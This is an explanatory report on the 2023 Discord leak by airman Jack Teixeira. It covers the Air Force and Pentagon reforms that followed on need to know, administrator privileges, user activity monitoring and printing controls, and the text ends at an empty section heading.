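# Changes to administrator privileges in Defense Department networks after the 2023 Discord leak

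## What happened in the Discord leak, and what access did the airman have?

In April 2023 FBI agents arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting top secret intelligence on Discord, an online chat platform. Teixeira worked as an IT specialist, not as an intelligence analyst. He kept other people's classified computers working, and the Air Force had given him access to a top secret network for that job. After the arrest the US Defense Department (since September 2025 also called the Department of War) reviewed and tightened its rules on access to classified information. Some of the changes concern administrators, also called privileged users, whose accounts can change a system's settings, accounts or software, or read data that ordinary users cannot. Every large network needs administrators, and so do the servers on which the department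 now runs AI models.

### Clearances, networks and accounts

Teixeira had a top secret clearance and access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). A clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, to trust a person with information up to a given classification level. The levels are based on the harm that disclosure could do. Under Executive Order 13526, information is confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, secret if the expected damage is "serious", and top secret if it is "exceptionally grave". SCI comes from or concerns intelligence sources, methods or analysis, and a person needs special access approval for it in addition to a clearance.

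Even that does not entitle anyone to read everything at their level. *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (2023), the FBI agent Patrick Lueckenhoff's sworn statement behind the charges, explains that a person must also have a "need to know", which means that an official duty requires them to see the particular information. An analyst who covers North Korea, for instance, may not browse reports on Ukraine out of curiosity. Need to know is much harder to build into a computer network than a clearance is, because it depends on the particular document and task, whereas a clearance belongs to a person and lasts for years.

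The Defense Department has two main classified networks. SIPRNet carries material classified up to secret. The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, or JWICS, carries top secret material and sensitive compartmented information (SCI). For users, JWICS works rather like a private internet, with websites and a way to search for intelligence reports and open them.

Most people on a network have an ordinary account, which lets them read files, send email and run programs already installed. An administrator account might also let them install software, reset another person's password, or change who can open a folder. Teixeira's unit set out this distinction in a user agreement that he initialled in July 2021, which prosecutors later attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023). Users promised not to install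 software, open files that network permissions closed to them, or "access, modify or configure any system administration resources". The system administrator generally handled new software.

On a second form, signed the same month, Teixeira personally committed to the need-to-know rule by promising to leave alone any file or record that his job did not require. The unit's agreement stated that the burden of protecting classified information ultimately fell on each person with access to the system.

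### The leak

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and served in the 102nd Intelligence Support Squadron, part of the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. Semafor's *How Jack Teixeira had access to highly classified Pentagon documents* cites experts who say the wing gathers and packages highly classified intelligence for some of the most senior US commanders. Officials have given his job several titles, including "Cyber Transport Systems Apprentice" and "Cyber Defense Operations Journeyman", but prosecutors said he mainly maintained and troubleshot the classified workstations of other members of the wing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*.

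The government approved the airman's clearance and SCI access on 29 June 2021, and that October he began the first of two tours on federal duty at the base. These dates come from the Air Force Inspector General's investigation of the leak, *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). Defense officials told ABC News that this level of clearance was typical for Air Force personnel in IT support.

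Accounts differ on when the posting began. In an affidavit written in the first days of the case, Lueckenhoff put it at about December 2022, based on one Discord user's account. Later, the Air Force Inspector General reported an FBI assessment that Teixeira started as early as February 2022, while prosecutors gave the date as "in or around January 2022". The published evidence better supports February. An audit of his searches on the classified network produced results going back to 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in April 2023 Teixeira himself asked a friend to find and delete his posts from February 2022.

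At first, Teixeira searched for intelligence reports at a secure workstation, read them, and typed up what he had learned on a Discord server, a set of private chat rooms that he ran. He told the other members that he left out a good deal because he was not going to type out 35 pages, and he invited requests for particular subjects. He changed his method around January 2023. According to the Discord user whom the FBI interviewed, he had become afraid of being caught transcribing at work, so he took documents home and photographed them there. By then superiors had twice warned him about his interest in intelligence, though members of his unit never gave security officials a full account.

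The photographs spread beyond his server. One showed a top secret document on the war in Ukraine, with troop movements on a particular date. According to agency logs, Teixeira opened that document in February 2023, about a day before another user reposted the information elsewhere. News organisations first reported the leak on or around 6 April. The same day, Teixeira used his government computer to search classified reporting for the word "leak", presumably to learn whether investigators had a suspect. On 7 April he told a friend to delete his messages and say nothing if anyone came looking. Agents later found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home in North Dighton, Massachusetts, where the FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023.

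### The criminal and military cases

A federal grand jury in Boston indicted Teixeira in June 2023. In March 2024 he pleaded guilty to six counts of willfully retaining and transmitting national defense information, an offence under the Espionage Act. His plea agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (2024) set a range of 132 to 200 months in prison, and prosecutors planned to seek 200. On 12 November 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years (180 months), according to Michael Casey's Associated Press article *Pentagon secrets leaker Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). He will then serve three years of supervised release.

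The plea agreement did not bind the military, which brought its own charges of obstructing justice and disobeying orders. Teixeira pleaded guilty to obstruction at a court-martial at Hanscom Air Force Base on 13 March 2025. Under the deal, prosecutors dropped the other charge, and he accepted a dishonorable discharge with no further confinement (ABC News, *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*). The judge, Vicki Marcus, approved those terms but rejected prosecutors' request for a written reprimand and a demotion (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice*, 2025).

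### Administrator rights or read access?

The published evidence does not quite support summarizing the leak as an IT administrator abusing his privileges, and this matters for judging the reforms that followed.

A technician sent to fix an analyst's JWICS workstation that will not print may need administrator rights to change the printer settings or reinstall software. Neither task involves reading the analyst's reports on Ukraine, but the technician could get to them in two ways. He could use his administrator rights to open the analyst's private folder, or to change the permissions so that his own account can open it. Or he could go back to his desk, log on as an ordinary user and search for "Ukraine".

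If Teixeira did the former, the fault was excess administrator privilege, which violated the principle that each account should have only the rights its task requires (least privilege). The obvious repairs are to limit what administrators can do, grant their privileges for an hour instead of permanently, and log how they use them.

If he did the latter, those repairs would have achieved very little, because he could have gone on reading even if the Air Force had taken away every administrator right he had. The fault in that case was that maintenance staff had too much read access. He needed to get onto the system, and doing so also let him see what was on it. To fix that, the department would have to give maintenance workers accounts that cannot open intelligence reports, or make the network check a user's need to know before it displays one.

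Most of the evidence suggests that the problem was Teixeira's read access. The Air Force Inspector General found that he had access to JWICS to perform system maintenance, and that this access let him view the intelligence there. The investigators did not describe him bypassing any controls. They noted that IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it but do not need the intelligence on it.

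The FBI's account of the logs is consistent with a curious user reading documents rather than an administrator abusing special rights. In a sworn declaration filed with the detention motion, Luke Church, a second agent on the case, described an audit of Teixeira's activity on a system that serves the whole US intelligence community. The audit found hundreds of searches, many of them about Russia and Ukraine, and separate data showed that he had opened hundreds of classified reports or documents. Church mentioned none of the other traces that an administrator's abuse might leave, such as altered permissions, newly created accounts, visits to other people's files or gaps in the logs.

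Colleagues noticed Teixeira looking at intelligence on top secret websites and, once, copying something onto a sticky note. Investigators concluded that any member of the night shift had "ample opportunity" to visit JWICS sites and print large amounts without detection, so his opportunity does not seem to have depended on privileges that only he had.

If Teixeira had misused administrator rights, prosecutors would have had good reason to say so in their detention motion, where they argued that he was too dangerous to release. They emphasized his technical training and argued that his "specialized IT skills" would presumably help him share secrets without anyone noticing immediately. They also attached his promise to stay away from system administration resources, but the U.S. Department of Justice never alleged that he had broken it. Prosecutors did call him an "administrator" in the motion,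 but they were referring to his role on his Discord server, which he appears to have deleted as investigators closed in.

The original complaint against Teixeira cited section 793(d) of the Espionage Act, which covers people who hold defense information lawfully. He later pleaded guilty under section 793(e), which covers unauthorized possession. A person with no need to know a document's contents can lack authority to possess it even if the computer system lets them open it. None of the six counts was for breaking into a computer. The plea agreement included a sentencing increase for abuse of a position of trust, which fairly describes what he did, whichever kind of access he used.

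However, this argument relies partly on what the court filings leave out. Prosecutors write bail motions and plea agreements to win hearings and settle cases, and they had no duty to publish a full forensic history. Teixeira very likely had administrator rights of some kind, because it is hard to troubleshoot other people's workstations without them. But the complaint, the detention motion and the plea agreement do not list his accounts, so it is unclear how far any such rights reached, including whether they extended beyond individual machines to JWICS itself.

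It is also unclear whether every JWICS user could have opened everything that Teixeira opened. SCI is divided into compartments, and some of the reports may have been visible to fewer people than others. Lueckenhoff swore only that the Ukraine document was accessible to Teixeira "by virtue of his employment", which could be true whether he used read access or administrator privileges. A log showing that he used an administrator account to reach restricted reports would disprove the read-access explanation, but nobody has published such a log.

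Teixeira most likely had access to JWICS because he did maintenance, and he seems to have read intelligence there much as an analyst would, without misusing an administrator account. Tighter control of administrator accounts would probably not have stopped him, though it may well be a good idea, since someone who did misuse such an account could do more damage than he did. Nor would it have addressed the last step of the leak, in which he carried documents out of a secure building. That was a failure of physical security, which applies equally to everyone who works in the room.

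## What did the Air Force investigation find about IT staff and need to know?

In April 2023, after the leak, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, ordered an investigation by the Inspector General, the service's internal watchdog. Investigators examined whether the 102nd Intelligence Wing had followed security rules and what its working environment was like. They also reviewed security policies and procedures outside the wing. The report is dated August 2023, and the Air Force released it on 11 December.

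The Air Force's administrative investigation left Teixeira's motives and actions to the separate criminal case handled by the FBI and the Justice Department. Most of its findings concern supervisors, training and paperwork. The few that directly concern IT staff fit the view that the main weakness was what maintenance workers could read, not what their administrator rights let them change.

### How the investigators divided the blame

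The investigators interviewed people in the unit and its chain of command. They reached their main conclusions by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a finding had to be more likely true than false. Separately, the Air Force Inspection Agency reviewed the wing's data, evaluated its security programs on site, interviewed its leaders, and held group sessions with 199 full-time and part-time members.

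In those sessions, 80% of participants called security training ineffective. They wanted it moved out of the wing's annual training day, where it competed with many other mandatory items, and turned into group discussions. Members had some reason to blame the training after a colleague's arrest, but they also admitted to poor security habits of their own. They trusted coworkers without checking their access or need to know, followed one another through secure doors, and did not always lock classified terminals when they stepped away. An administrator's unlocked terminal is a greater risk because anyone who sits down at it gets the administrator's rights.

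The investigators concluded that Teixeira was the primary cause of the leak. They listed two direct contributing factors: colleagues who failed to report what they knew, and a practice of giving IT staff intelligence briefings. The indirect factors were inconsistent rules on reporting, confusion between system access and need to know, inconsistent definitions of need to know, slow discipline, unsupervised night shifts, and background-check results that never reached the unit.

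Calling the confusion about access "indirect" is debatable. Colleagues' silence prolonged the leak, but Teixeira could not have started it without being able to read the reports.

### Four warnings

In July or August 2022 someone saw Teixeira viewing intelligence on top secret websites and told his supervisor. Nobody put it in writing.

On 15 September a member of the unit saw Teixeira doing it again, this time while writing on a sticky note. Someone confronted him and told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he shredded it. His supervisor and another member wrote a memorandum for record, which is an informal note for the file. Teixeira was ordered to stop taking notes on classified material and to stop any research his duties did not require. Nobody told the proper security official about the incident.

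At an intelligence briefing on 25 October, Teixeira asked very detailed questions and even tried to answer some, apparently using top secret material. When leaders questioned this, he said the information was classified but also available from "open sources", which seems to have been untrue. He received another order to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, and the unit wrote another memo, but again nobody told the proper security official.

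On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw Teixeira viewing intelligence again. By then, people higher up in the squadron knew about three of the four incidents. After some internal discussion, security officials received what the investigators called a "substantially minimized version" of the concerns, without the memos, and did not inquire further.

The investigators concluded that three people understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do so. Members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". However, the investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was disclosing anything, according to Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs' *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, the press release that accompanied the report. His supervisors seem to have thought he was just overly curious.

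The investigators thought a full report from any of the three might have shortened the leak by several months. The dates support this, since a report in September 2022 would have reached security officials seven months before the arrest. Even a complete report on 30 January might have kept Teixeira from opening the Ukraine document in February. But if he began posting in February 2022, as the FBI believes, better reporting could hardly have prevented the leak, because the first of these sightings came about five months later.

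All four warnings came from people who happened to be looking at his screen or listening to him, not from monitoring software. The Air Force's Counter-Insider Threat Hub combines monitoring and audit data with personnel, medical and police records. A wing's information protection office is supposed to report concerns to the hub through the major command. The investigators wrote that early notice and an ability to spot unusual behaviour proactively would have let the hub use its full capabilities.

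After the September and October incidents, the unit relied on orders to Teixeira, although it could also have asked for a change to his account. In January, he could still open the same kind of material.

Bureaucracy partly explains all these memos. Teixeira was on federal duty, so his local supervisors had to coordinate any discipline with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Some witnesses said this took extra time, and the investigators thought supervisors might settle for a verbal warning or a memo to avoid it. Guidance on reporting was also inconsistent, and some members wrongly believed telling a supervisor was enough.

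The unit also did not know that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for clearances, had found some negative information about Teixeira. It was not enough to deny him a clearance, but there were indications that he could have been subject to enhanced monitoring. The agency did not routinely share such details with units.

### Why maintenance staff were reading intelligence

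Teixeira's unit encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings, under the slogan "know your why". The unit thought they would do their jobs better if they understood the mission and why the classified networks had to keep running. This reasoning is understandable, since network maintenance can be dull and its purpose hard to see.

The investigators called the unit's intelligence briefings for IT staff improper. The briefings gave the staff information classified at a higher level than they needed to understand the mission, and made people less sure when to question someone's need to know. For example, if a unit regularly briefs a technician on a foreign war, a colleague who sees the technician reading about that war has no obvious reason to object.

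Some people in the wing, not only IT staff, wrongly believed that anyone with the right clearance and a JWICS account was allowed to examine whatever they could find there. The mistake was natural, because employees in most workplaces can assume they are allowed to read any file they can open.

The investigators' most important finding for administrators was that IT specialists can maintain a system without access to the intelligence on it. This makes access much easier to restrict for a maintenance worker than for an analyst, whose need to know changes with each assignment. In principle, the network could block the worker from viewing any intelligence. A technician might still glimpse a report while repairing the machine that displays it, and administrator rights may offer a way around the block. But it would have stopped an IT specialist from simply searching for reports, as Teixeira appears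 to have done.

### A definition made for paper

The investigators also criticized the usual definition of need to know. Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, defines it as a determination by an authorized holder of classified information that a prospective recipient requires that information for an official task, so the responsibility lies with the person who shares it.

This works well enough for a paper file, because the officer who has it can decide whether a colleague who asks to see it needs it for work. On JWICS, an author may publish a report on a website where a stranger finds it through a search months later. Nobody considers at that point whether the reader's duties require it. The author may have changed jobs, and the web server checks only what someone has programmed it to check. The investigators therefore called the older approach insufficient for the growing amount of digital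 classified information.

The investigators preferred a broader principle that also requires readers to acquire only the information essential to their own assigned work. Only a limited number of security standards included this principle. However, it did apply to top secret SCI, and Teixeira had signed a very similar promise in 2021, so a better definition would probably not have stopped him.

It might have helped his colleagues, though. Under the broader principle, a technician who reads a report without needing it for work has already broken a rule, even if he never shows it to anyone, so a witness has a definite violation to report. The rule still relies on people's honesty unless the network enforces it or somebody checks the logs.

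### Night shifts and printing

Teixeira worked on a three-person night crew. When the wing had no intelligence mission at night, the crew were the only people in a facility approved for open storage, where top secret material can be kept outside a safe. Their main duties were making sure the heating and air conditioning worked and answering the phones. Sometimes a crew member spent hours alone doing maintenance tasks in another part of the building.

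The facility had no controls for monitoring print jobs and no rules about printed products. This is the investigation's clearest example of a missing technical safeguard. A system that recorded each print job and flagged large or unusual ones might have caught Teixeira once he began taking documents home, though it would not have caught him earlier, when he was typing up what he had read. Print controls apply to every user, but administrators who maintain the printers may be able to switch off the recording, so the records should go to someone outside the maintenance team.

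The Inspection Agency traced many of these problems to the wing's leaders. It found that the information security program had lacked meaningful activity before 2023. Leaders had focused on immediate needs, such as processing clearances and granting access, and had not supported the program enough. They should also have noticed the known concerns in inspection data going back to 2020.

### Whom the Air Force punished

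Starting on 7 September 2023, Air National Guard leaders disciplined 15 people for dereliction of duty. Defense One's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) reported that they ranged from staff sergeant to colonel. Some lost their positions, and others received non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a court-martial. The Associated Press later reported that some of the measures were letters in service members' files.

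The wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his command. Enrique Dovalo, who led the wing's intelligence group, received administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policies. The Air Force also permanently removed two commanders it had already suspended, one from Teixeira's squadron and the other from the detachment that handled administration for members on federal duty. The Air Force described discipline for failures of leadership and oversight but did not mention penalties for how anyone had configured JWICS accounts.

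### What the Air Force changed

Kendall had concluded within weeks of the arrest that need to know was the problem. He told a congressional hearing that spring that the rule needed much more rigorous enforcement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He made the same point to reporters in May, according to Lolita C. Baldor's Associated Press article *Air Force looks to tighten access to classified data after intel leak*.

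He also ordered every unit to hold a security "stand-down", a pause in normal work, within 30 days. In a memo quoted by The Washington Times (2023), he told units to "validate the need to know for each person's access". In December, Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs listed six further reforms that it described as implemented or under way. The table sorts all seven measures by what they change.

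| Measure | What it changes | How it touches administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-down to review compliance, train staff and validate need to know | Training and supervision; technical access only where a unit removed someone's access | Same as other staff |
| Better need-to-know enforcement for electronic and paper information | Possibly technical access, but the Air Force named no method | Could limit what an IT specialist can open |
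| More guidance on layered physical security for facilities and systems | Mainly physical security | Same as others in the building |
| Clearer duties to report worrying behaviour | Reporting | Colleagues should report IT staff who seek out intelligence |
| Proper hand-off in personnel security systems when someone transfers | Supervision and records | Same as other staff |
| More emphasis on cyber hygiene | Everyday habits, such as locking a screen | Same as other staff, though an administrator's lapse may do more damage |
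| Better security training | Training | Same as other staff |

Enforcing need to know for electronic information is the only measure that clearly could stop IT staff from reading intelligence, but it is also the vaguest. It could mean that the Air Force restricted maintenance accounts or tightened permissions on reports, but it could also mean a memo reminding people of the rule. Validating everyone's access is useful, but its effect also depends on how it is done. Teixeira needed a JWICS account to do his job, so a reviewer who checked only whether he needed the account would have approved it. To catch the problem, the reviewer would also have had to check what the account could open.

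### Evidence that the changes happened

The Air Force suspended the mission of the 102nd Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Group, the part of the wing that Dovalo led, in mid-April 2023. The group resumed work on 1 June 2024. Before that, a team from another intelligence wing spent two weeks watching it work, according to the Associated Press' *Air National Guard unit that was suspended after classified documents leak* (2024). Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokeswoman, told the AP that the wing had adopted a new structure to improve oversight of the group, made required changes to security procedures, and fixed other problems that the Inspector General had identified. Inspectors also sampled security procedures and culture across the wing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

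Outsiders checked, and the Air Force held back the mission until they had finished. But neither Stefanek nor the Massachusetts National Guard's *102nd Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Group Returns to Mission* (2024) describes any change to what an IT specialist's account can open. The Guard said that the wing had accepted the findings and made the required changes. It also blamed the leak on "a failure in integrity of one person", which is hard to reconcile with the investigation's finding that three others had deliberately withheld reports. Inspectors tested the wing again in June 2026, but *102nd Intelligence Wing tests mission capabilities during combat readiness inspection* (Concepcion Adorno, 2026) describes that exercise as a test of its readiness to operate under attack.

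The most concrete follow-up across the Air Force is a requirement for physical inspections. In August 2025 the Department of the Air Force (2025) reissued a year-old memorandum that requires random entry and exit inspections every quarter at vaults and open-storage areas with large amounts of classified information. The installation commander decides which areas qualify. The inspections target the last step of the leak, the removal of papers from the building, and apply equally to administrators and other staff. Four inspections a year will miss most individual trips. If each lasts one day, someone who takes out documents on a single random day has about a 1 in 90 chance of encountering an inspection, although repeated trips raise the risk.

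In March 2026, nearly three years after the arrest, the Department of the Air Force (2026) added Zero Trust to its manual on SCI security and the cybersecurity of intelligence systems. Under this security model, the network checks each request for access wherever it comes from. This technical instruction is much closer to the problem of an IT specialist who can search for intelligence reports. But the Air Force was following a direction from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and an instruction to adopt Zero Trust does not show that any maintenance worker's account has changed.

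## What did the Pentagon order in 2023?

While investigators examined Teixeira's wing, the Pentagon looked for weaknesses across the Defense Department. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, signed memos on 17 April and 30 June 2023. John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer (CIO), signed another on 24 April. Sherman's memo applied most directly to the people who run networks, because in it he told system owners to remove privileged accounts from anyone who no longer needed them. Austin's memos dealt mostly with paper documents, personnel records and secure rooms.

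### Austin's memo of 17 April

On 14 April, the day after the arrest, Austin ordered a 45-day review of the department's security policies, led by Ronald Moultrie, the under secretary for intelligence and security. Meanwhile, in a 17 April memo to all personnel, Austin told every component (military departments, defense agencies, combatant commands and other major parts of the department) to check its practices against existing standards and report to Moultrie by 2 May (Department of Defense, 2023).

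Most of these standards concern physical security, such as approved locks, locking courier bags, clear desks and end-of-day checks. Austin also reminded staff that they may not put nonpublic information on outside messaging services, even in groups that seem private.

Austin's instructions on networks take up one short paragraph. Components had to review whether they complied with the rules on access controls, auditing and user activity monitoring (UAM), which means recording and analysing what individual users do on a network to spot insider threats. Austin added that they "should further adhere" to least privilege in access to classified data, which is weaker wording than the "required" he used for most of the other standards. He applied least privilege to what data a person can read, not to the power to change a system. That was the right target given how Teixeira seems to have found his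 reports, but a component could comply fully without looking at its administrator accounts.

Austin also told components outside the intelligence community to review everyone with SCI access and confirm that each person still needed it. This review probably would not have caught Teixeira. The intelligence arms of the military services belong to the intelligence community, so it is unclear whether the order covered a wing like his. Even if it did, his maintenance work gave a reviewer an easy reason to approve his access, as it did in the Air Force's own check.

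The memo ends with steps officials might take later. One was to bar most users from printing on JWICS without special permission. This would have hindered Teixeira only in the later stage of the leak, as would the print monitoring that his facility lacked. In May, Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh said the department had "taken steps to limit printing capabilities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Austin approves changes to classified information handling following leaks*. She did not name a network in the remarks it quoted.

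Officials had already begun another possible step, pruning email distribution lists. Singh gave the example of someone who moves to a new job in the department but still receives the old office's classified emails. According to Breaking Defense's *After leak, Pentagon purges some users’ access to classified programs*, she said officials had removed people from lists but would not say how many. Pruning the lists is sensible, but Teixeira searched for reports himself and did not need anyone to email them to him.

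### The chief information officer's data call

A week later Sherman sent components a "data call", an order to submit information. Each component's CIO had to certify by 26 May, through a reporting tool called CyberScope, that the component's systems and networks met several requirements. Sherman planned to use the answers for a "cybersecurity scorecard". The fullest public account of the order is DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO issues ‘data call’ to assess compliance with information security protocols*.

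The requirement most relevant to the leak was that owners of repositories, the systems that store classified reports, restrict access according to need to know "and not simply level of clearance". If a repository holding reports on Ukraine and North Korea checks only clearances, anyone with the right one can open both sets. Under Sherman's rule, the owner should limit each set to people whose duties require it, which would exclude a technician from both.

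However, Sherman's examples of how to restrict access were limits on printing, reviews of distribution lists and encrypted email. These are all much easier than sorting a large archive by who needs what. A component CIO with about a month to certify might have done only these and left the search page unchanged.

Sherman also ordered system owners to remove privileged accounts and access for people who no longer needed them, according to DefenseScoop. Nextgov's *DOD components on the clock to certify compliance with classified access rules* paraphrased the same passage more loosely, as removing accounts that should no longer have access to information. Neither outlet quoted the sentence in full, so its exact scope is a little uncertain.

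On either reading, the order mainly affects accounts that people no longer need. If an administrator moves from the network team to a training post and her old account still works, someone should delete it, because a thief might use a forgotten account without anyone noticing. But a technician who remains in the job still needs his account. Nothing in the published descriptions of the memo would have made his administrator rights expire after a repair or stopped him from using them on unrelated folders.

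System owners also had to minimize the privileges given to software. Programs can have administrator rights too. A backup program, for instance, may need to read every folder on a server. Whoever controls that program can then read every folder, even if their personal account doesn't allow it.

The remaining requirements concerned logs and monitoring. Components had to turn on auditing wherever systems process, store or transmit classified information. They also had to install user activity monitoring (UAM) on classified workstations and other endpoints, with "triggers", the rules that determine which behaviour raises an alert. Sherman promised a minimum set of triggers for all components. He wanted insider-threat teams to manage the monitoring actively, and he singled out systems that host websites and collaboration tools for top secret data. Teixeira had been reading on websites of this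 kind when colleagues looked over his shoulder and caught him.

As with print records, an administrator who maintains the monitoring program or the log server may be able to switch off the recording. The reports on Sherman's memo do not mention any rule requiring someone other than the administrator to hold the logs. Such a rule may be among the baseline security controls in Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems, which applies to systems that handle classified information or certain military and intelligence functions. ExecutiveGov's *John Sherman Directs DOD Components & Services to Review Access Control* noted that components had to report on those controls too.

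### Who checked JWICS?

Sherman's requirements covered both SIPRNet and top secret systems such as JWICS, according to a passage of the memo that Nextgov quoted. The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for protecting SCI, including SCI that the Defense Department holds, so Sherman could not collect the JWICS certifications himself. He wrote that reporting on SCI systems, "including [the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System]", would go through the channels of the director's office. He said he would guide the work on those systems together with Moultrie and that office's CIO.

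This arrangement makes sense because intelligence agencies outside the department also put their reports on JWICS and have an interest in who can open them. But it makes the scorecard harder to interpret. Teixeira read the leaked intelligence on JWICS, and Sherman's scorecard may have covered mainly the other networks. A component could have scored well while an IT specialist at one of its bases could still search top secret reports.

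### Reminders

David McKeown, Sherman's deputy, acknowledged that little of this was new. In an onstage interview in May 2023, transcribed in GovExec's *Opening Keynote* (2023), he described the office's guidance as "sort of reminders" of what people were already supposed to do, such as logging who opens and downloads files. The department had pushed hard years earlier to install monitoring software on all its classified networks, and his staff were "just rechecking" that it was still there and that its rules would catch odd behaviour.

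He also admitted that the department was "not really logging everything that we should right now". The certifications were due within days, so unless components fixed this very quickly, some must have either reported gaps or certified more than they had done.

Like the Air Force investigators, McKeown put part of the blame on network access that went beyond people's need to know. His office wanted tighter controls on some repositories and automated checks before people could reach documents. He thought such controls would help as long as the data stayed on a computer. Once somebody prints a page or photographs a screen, protecting the information falls to the people who guard the building and vet the staff.

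### The 45-day review

Moultrie's team finished its review while the Air Force investigation was still going on. It sent components 50 questions about personnel security, the safeguarding of information, physical security, and training. Components assessed themselves, according to *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review* (Clark, 2023), an article for the department's news service.

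Federal News Network reported that the department did not release the review itself. The department published a fact sheet, *Department of Defense 2023 security review: findings and recommendations* (Department of Defense, 2023), and officials briefed reporters anonymously on 5 July.

A senior official said at the briefing that "there wasn't a single point of failure" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon review finds no 'single point of failure' in Discord leaks*). The official thought that several factors contribute to any security incident, and blamed ambiguous policies for inconsistent practice in units far from headquarters. The numbers of secure facilities and people with clearances had also grown. Officials told Bertuca (2023, *DOD working new information security policies following leak*) that the department had no systemic problem in protecting classified information.

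These findings deserve less weight than their official origin suggests. The team did not examine the specifics of Teixeira's case, an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, so it could not determine what had failed at his base. A self-assessment is also a poor way to find weaknesses that staff do not recognize. The members of Teixeira's wing who misunderstood the need-to-know rule, for example, might well have answered that they enforced it.

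On 20 July 2023, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General announced a classified report on lessons from its earlier work on protecting classified information (DoD OIG, 2023). The office had issued 55 reports on the subject between 2013 and 2023, with 690 recommendations in total. The announcement does not show how many of the recommendations concerned administrators.

### Austin's memo of 30 June

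Austin issued 14 directives based on the review. DefenseScoop's *Sec. Austin issues new guidance to streamline Pentagon’s protection of classified information* described many of them, and other outlets added details. Most were about identifying personnel and where they were. By 31 August, components had to produce plans for entering all their personnel in the department's security databases and assigning each person to a security management office, which tracks that person's clearance and access.

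The background-check results that never reached Teixeira's unit show why records like these matter. A supervisor who knew about them might have taken the first sighting of Teixeira on an intelligence website more seriously. Austin ordered a pilot project with the Air Force to get such information to commanders and supervisors more easily.

Austin also told components outside the intelligence community to confirm by the end of September that their staff needed access to SCI, and to make sure each person had a nondisclosure agreement on file. He had ordered much the same check in April, so either components had not finished it or he wanted it done more thoroughly.

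Several directives concerned secure rooms. Moultrie had to set up a central system for tracking the rooms, and components had to enforce the ban on personal electronic devices inside them and plan for equipment that detects phones. These measures make it harder to photograph a screen. The device ban also applies to administrators who work in the rooms.

Two of the directives could affect accounts on the network. Austin ordered a plan, due within 90 days, for a joint office to oversee user activity monitoring across all the department's networks. He also told Moultrie, Sherman and others to begin a "phased approach" to managing access to classified data by 28 August. The phrase is vague, but a senior official told reporters it concerned need to know for electronic documents, including which credentials a person's "digital passport" must contain before a document will open. Such a check could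 have stopped Teixeira. However, the official described what the department was working toward, and no published account of the directive gives a date by which the checks had to be working on JWICS.

The table lists the main orders in all three memos.

| Memo | Order | Deadline | Does it touch administrators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 17 April | Review access controls, auditing and UAM on classified networks; follow least privilege for data | Report by 2 May | Yes, as users of the network; nothing specific on their privileges |
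| Austin, 17 April | Recheck all SCI access outside the intelligence community | Report by 2 May | Same as other staff |
| Austin, 17 April | Allow JWICS printing only by exception | None; a possible step | Same as other staff |
| Sherman, 24 April | Restrict data repositories by need to know | Certify by 26 May | Yes; limits what IT staff can read with ordinary accounts |
| Sherman, 24 April | Remove privileged accounts that people no longer need | Certify by 26 May | Yes, directly |
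| Sherman, 24 April | Minimize the privileges of software | Certify by 26 May | Yes; closes an indirect route to data |
| Sherman, 24 April | Turn on auditing and UAM | Certify by 26 May | Yes, if administrators cannot switch them off |
| Austin, 30 June | Plan to enter all personnel in security databases and assign them to security offices | 31 August | Same as other staff |
| Austin, 30 June | Begin a phased approach to managing access to classified data | 28 August | Possibly; depends on the method |
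| Austin, 30 June | Confirm SCI need and nondisclosure agreements outside the intelligence community | End of September | Same as other staff |
| Austin, 30 June | Plan a joint office for insider threats and monitoring | Within 90 days | Indirectly, through monitoring |
| Austin, 30 June | Appoint top secret control officers | Guidance "immediately" | Mainly when they handle paper or removable drives |
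| Austin, 30 June | Track secure rooms centrally | End of 2023 | Same as other staff |

### Top secret control officers

A top secret control officer keeps a register of who has received, copied, moved or destroyed top secret documents, and takes an inventory at least once a year. The Washington Times (2023) described the new control officers as people who would monitor users of classified material, but their job is closer to record-keeping.

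The rules for this post were an example of the confusion that the reviewers complained about. In April Austin wrote that components had to comply with "policy requirements" to designate such officers, citing the department's information security manual. In July an official acknowledged that the officers were optional under the department's public policy but mandatory under other policies. By then Austin had tried to settle the matter by calling for guidance that would make them mandatory.

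The department amended the first volume of its manual, *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), on 17 January 2025, more than 18 months after Austin's order. The amended text still contains the sentence "TSCOs are not required", then permits appointing one where needed. The amendment dealt with other subjects, and Austin's order may bind components through separate guidance, but a security manager who looks up the rule in the manual will find the opposite of what Austin ordered.

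It probably makes little difference to administrators either way. The register covers paper and physical media, such as disk drives, but not SCI, which has its own rules. When a technician opens a report in a web browser on JWICS, a control officer has nothing to record. An administrator who copied top secret files that aren't SCI to a removable drive would have to register it, but presumably wouldn't if they planned to steal it.

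### Security and sharing

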